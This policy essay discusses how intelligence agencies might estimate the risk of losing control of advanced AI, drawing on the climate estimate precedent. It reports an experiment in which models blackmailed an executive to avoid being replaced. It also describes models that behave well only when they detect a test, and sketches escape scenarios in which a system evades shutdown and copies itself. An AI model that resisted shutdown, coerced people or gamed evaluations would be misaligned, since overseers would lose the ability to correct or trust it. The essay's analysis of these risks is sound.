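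The two groups disagree less about next year's models than about what happens afterwards. The view of Kapoor and his colleagues would justify a much longer horizon for estimates of jobs or economic growth. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a developer can run a powerful system inside its own company long before a bank or a ministry has learned to use it. The disagreement that matters for loss of control is whether AI can do the open-ended parts of research well enough to keep improving itself, and analysts could watch for evidence on that.

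An AI estimate would therefore need a horizon of two or three years and a review every few months. Bengio's group found that its reports came out too rarely, and issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. Some intelligence officers would object that working quickly leads to mistakes. The agencies wrote their mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in about three weeks. Forecasters who have just moved their date forward by more than a year may also move it back, and an agency that followed every revision would soon lose its readers' trust. Analysts could partly address this by keeping the forecast of AI's abilities separate from the rest of the estimate, as the Council did with its energy forecast in 2021, so that they can replace one part without reopening the others.

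### Evidence inside companies

Analysts may need better estimates of how likely a capable AI system is to escape control more than they need better forecasts of AI's abilities. In an example with invented figures, the chance that somebody builds a system capable of escaping control by the end of 2028 is between 20 and 80 per cent, and the chance of an escape if somebody does is between 1 and 20 per cent. The combined chance is then between 0.2 and 16 per cent, and the top of the range is 80 times the bottom. If forecasters could fix the first figure at 50 per cent, the range would narrow to 0.5 to 10 per cent, a factor of 20. If testers could fix the second at 5 per cent instead, it would narrow to 1 to 4 per cent, a factor of four.

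In this example, officials would learn most from knowing how well developers' controls work, but much of the evidence belongs to the companies. They run unreleased models, and they know how often a model has ignored an instruction and how close the failures came to causing harm. Outsiders usually can't check a company's account of its own model the way a climate analyst could check a temperature record, by downloading it.

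The MEDEA programme, which let scientists with security clearances study the agencies' secret data, is a useful precedent. A similar group could examine AI companies' internal test results and incident records and publish what it found without revealing how the models work. The SAFE AI Act would do part of this by putting government evaluators inside the companies.

The government owned MEDEA's data, however, and had little to lose by sharing pictures of sea ice. An AI company that admits to a control failure may lose customers and government contracts, and may invite regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes that Trump's memorandum requires agencies to terminate certain contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including one that AI must be controllable. A supplier might reasonably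 fear that frank reports of failures would count against it. Voluntary arrangements do little about this. In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Such audits could produce the evidence that analysts need, but only if someone outside the companies sees the results.

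In one respect, AI suits intelligence analysts better than climate did. Fingar's team could not judge a climate model, but analysts spend their careers judging people who know a secret and have reasons to slant what they say about it. An AI company's report on the safety of its own systems is that kind of source. Analysts would ask how the company knows, what it gains if people believe it, and whether anyone independent has seen the same thing.

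### A danger made at home

The 2021 estimate left out the effects of climate change on the United States. This made it somewhat less relevant but did not weaken the analysis, because the IPCC had already counted American emissions along with every other country's.

The same rule would seriously weaken an AI estimate, because many of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Analysts who looked only at foreign companies would miss the places where a loss of control may be most likely to begin, and no body like the IPCC would already have assessed them. Yet there are good reasons for the rule. Presidential orders limit what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, including American companies. Few people would want the CIA to recruit informants at a software company in San Francisco, even to find out whether its models were safe.

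One solution is a joint document. Civilian testers in the Commerce or Energy Department would write the part on American systems, using what companies must disclose or agree to show them, and the intelligence agencies would write the part on foreign systems. The Climate Security Advisory Council similarly brought together government scientists and intelligence analysts, though the scientists reviewed the analysts' work.

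The agencies could start on the foreign half without new instructions. Trump's memorandum already tells them to study foreign AI "governance and policies" that pose a threat, which arguably covers poor safety rules at a Chinese laboratory. Secret collection would be more useful here than it was on climate. A government that had lost control of an AI system might well hide the fact, as Beijing hid facts about the first cases of Covid-19, and other governments would badly want to know.

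Civil liberties groups could fairly answer that joint documents tend to lead to joint operations. Once intelligence officers depend on domestic testers for half of an estimate, they will want to see the raw data, and then to suggest what to collect. Companies that now talk to civilian testers might stop. Congress could reduce the danger by letting the two groups share only finished findings, but then the analysts would again be relying, as they did in 2008, on work they couldn't check.

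### Accidents, attackers and systems that resist

Climate hazards such as drought have no intent behind them. This made climate change awkward to assess for agencies that think in terms of capability and intent, but it kept the analysis simple. An intelligence estimate on AI would have to address three kinds of danger at once.

Misuse of AI involves an attacker, so the agencies can assess it without the lessons from climate change. Accidents are close to the climate case because they have no adversary. Analysts can assess the risk that a badly tested system will shut down a power grid by multiplying the probability by the damage, as an insurer would, and then ask how governments would react. ODNI's 2026 threat assessment already covers accidental releases of germs from laboratories, so the agencies accept that a mistake can be a threat.

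The third kind has no precedent in climate. A system might pursue an aim nobody gave it, or pursue its given aim in ways its operators would forbid, and resist their attempts to stop it. *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, describes an experiment that gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one version, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Several of the models usually threatened to expose him. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary office. But it shows that a model can behave in a way an intelligence officer would call hostile without anyone having asked it to.

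Analysts can ask what an advanced AI system is able to do, what access it has, and how often it resists correction in tests. They don't have to decide whether it really wants anything. But unlike rainfall, a model may behave differently when it is being measured. The 2026 International AI Safety Report noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Counterintelligence officers have long experience with sources who change their behavior when they think someone is watching, and their methods may be more useful for this problem than anything in the climate estimates.

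That suggestion carries a risk of its own, because agencies that have spent 80 years looking for adversaries are likely to see one in a computer program if encouraged to. They might mistake a software fault for a plan, or concentrate on the most sinister explanation when the cause was an ordinary accident. They might also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for something people did deliberately, since a state that attacked a rival with AI could claim that it had lost control. The safest course is to write about the three dangers separately and to explain how analysts would tell them apart in a real incident.

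### When the minority is not small

In 2021 the Council could set aside the most extreme views on climate because few scientists held them. On AI, many researchers hold views at each end of the debate. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while many others thought the chance was tiny.

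Some officials are also worried. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked in the Defense Department. The count doesn't show how common this view is in government, and officials and researchers who worry about AI are more likely to answer questions about it.

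These surveys are good evidence that the 2021 rule can't be applied, because setting aside either everyone who expects a catastrophe or everyone who thinks the idea absurd would discard a large part of the field. They are weak support for any estimate of the true risk, since a researcher who is expert at making models faster may know no more than anyone else about whether a future model will escape.

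A stress test, which the National Research Council recommended for climate, would serve better than a rule about whose views to count. Analysts would assume that a serious loss of control had happened, then work out what would fail and who would do what. They could do this without agreeing on how likely it was. The test would also give the sceptics a fair hearing, because the analysts would have to explain how a system running on a computer had caused a disaster. According to Klippenstein, RAND researchers tried something similar for extinction. They looked at engineered pathogens, nuclear war and geoengineering, and found large practical obstacles on each route.

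Fingar, who thought that intelligence agencies tend to overstate dangers, would probably have worried that a stress test on runaway AI would leak within days and be taken for a prediction. In climate, the well-supported middle of the forecast could balance a frightening scenario. An AI estimate has no such middle, so readers might remember only the scenario. The analysts could limit the damage by publishing a mild case beside the severe one, such as a system that escapes but does little beyond costing a company some money.

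### What an estimate might look like

The following outline adapts the 2021 format. It keeps probabilities and confidence levels in separate sentences, as the agencies' analytic standards require.

The following estimate of the risks to the United States from loss of control of advanced AI, until 31 December 2028, is only an illustration. The agencies have issued no such document, and all the probabilities and ratings are invented. The estimate takes its account of what AI systems can do from the International AI Safety Report and US government testers, and its range of expert forecasts from a panel whose members have declared their interests. The intelligence agencies did not evaluate the science. Its key judgment is that it is very unlikely (8 per cent) that, by that date, an AI system will keep running without human help for at least 72 hours on computers outside its operator's control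 after the operator has tried to shut it down. The forecast assumes that no major new law on AI takes effect, and it comes true if the operator, its government or official testers in two countries publicly confirm the event. Government testers have moderate confidence about what today's systems can do and low confidence about whether developers' controls would hold. The panel has low confidence about what systems will be able to do by the end of 2028, and the intelligence agencies have low to moderate confidence about how foreign governments would respond. The judgment would change if a system resisted a shutdown in real use, even briefly; if independent testers found a reliable way to tell when a model behaves well only because it has detected a test; if AI still could not replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027; or if a government concealed an AI accident or treated another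 country's accident as an attack. To stress-test the estimate, analysts would consider which governments would suspect an attack, and what they would do, if a Chinese developer lost control of a system that spread through foreign networks and Beijing denied it for two weeks.

The judgment is deliberately narrow. It leaves out what the system does after it escapes, because an escape is easier to confirm than a motive or a chain of consequences. The 72-hour requirement excludes a program that takes only an afternoon to stop. The judgment also excludes cases where a person steals a model and runs it elsewhere, which the agencies would assess as theft.

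A forecast about whether an operator will lose control of an AI system is still harder to check than a temperature forecast. Anyone can look up temperature readings, but an operator who lost control of a system might never admit it, and the analysts would then get credit they hadn't earned. Official testers would help only if they had access to the evidence. A second forecast about something easier to observe would make the analysts' record depend less on operators' admissions. For example, analysts could give the probability that, by the end of 2027, government testers will report a model that can copy itself to an outside computer, pay for its own computing and avoid a shutdown, all within a closed test.

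The assumption that no new laws will pass raises a more awkward problem. In 2008 the analysts could ignore climate policy because nothing governments did about emissions would change the weather much before 2030, but Congress could change the risk from AI within a year. If Congress read the estimate and forced companies to contain their models, the escape might never happen, and the 8 per cent would look like a false alarm to anyone who had forgotten that it assumed no new laws.

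The analysts could publish two figures, one under current law and one assuming strict containment rules. Officials would find the difference between them more useful than either figure alone. But publishing both would bring the agencies very close to recommending a law, which they carefully avoided doing on climate, and members of Congress who opposed the law would point that out in hearings.
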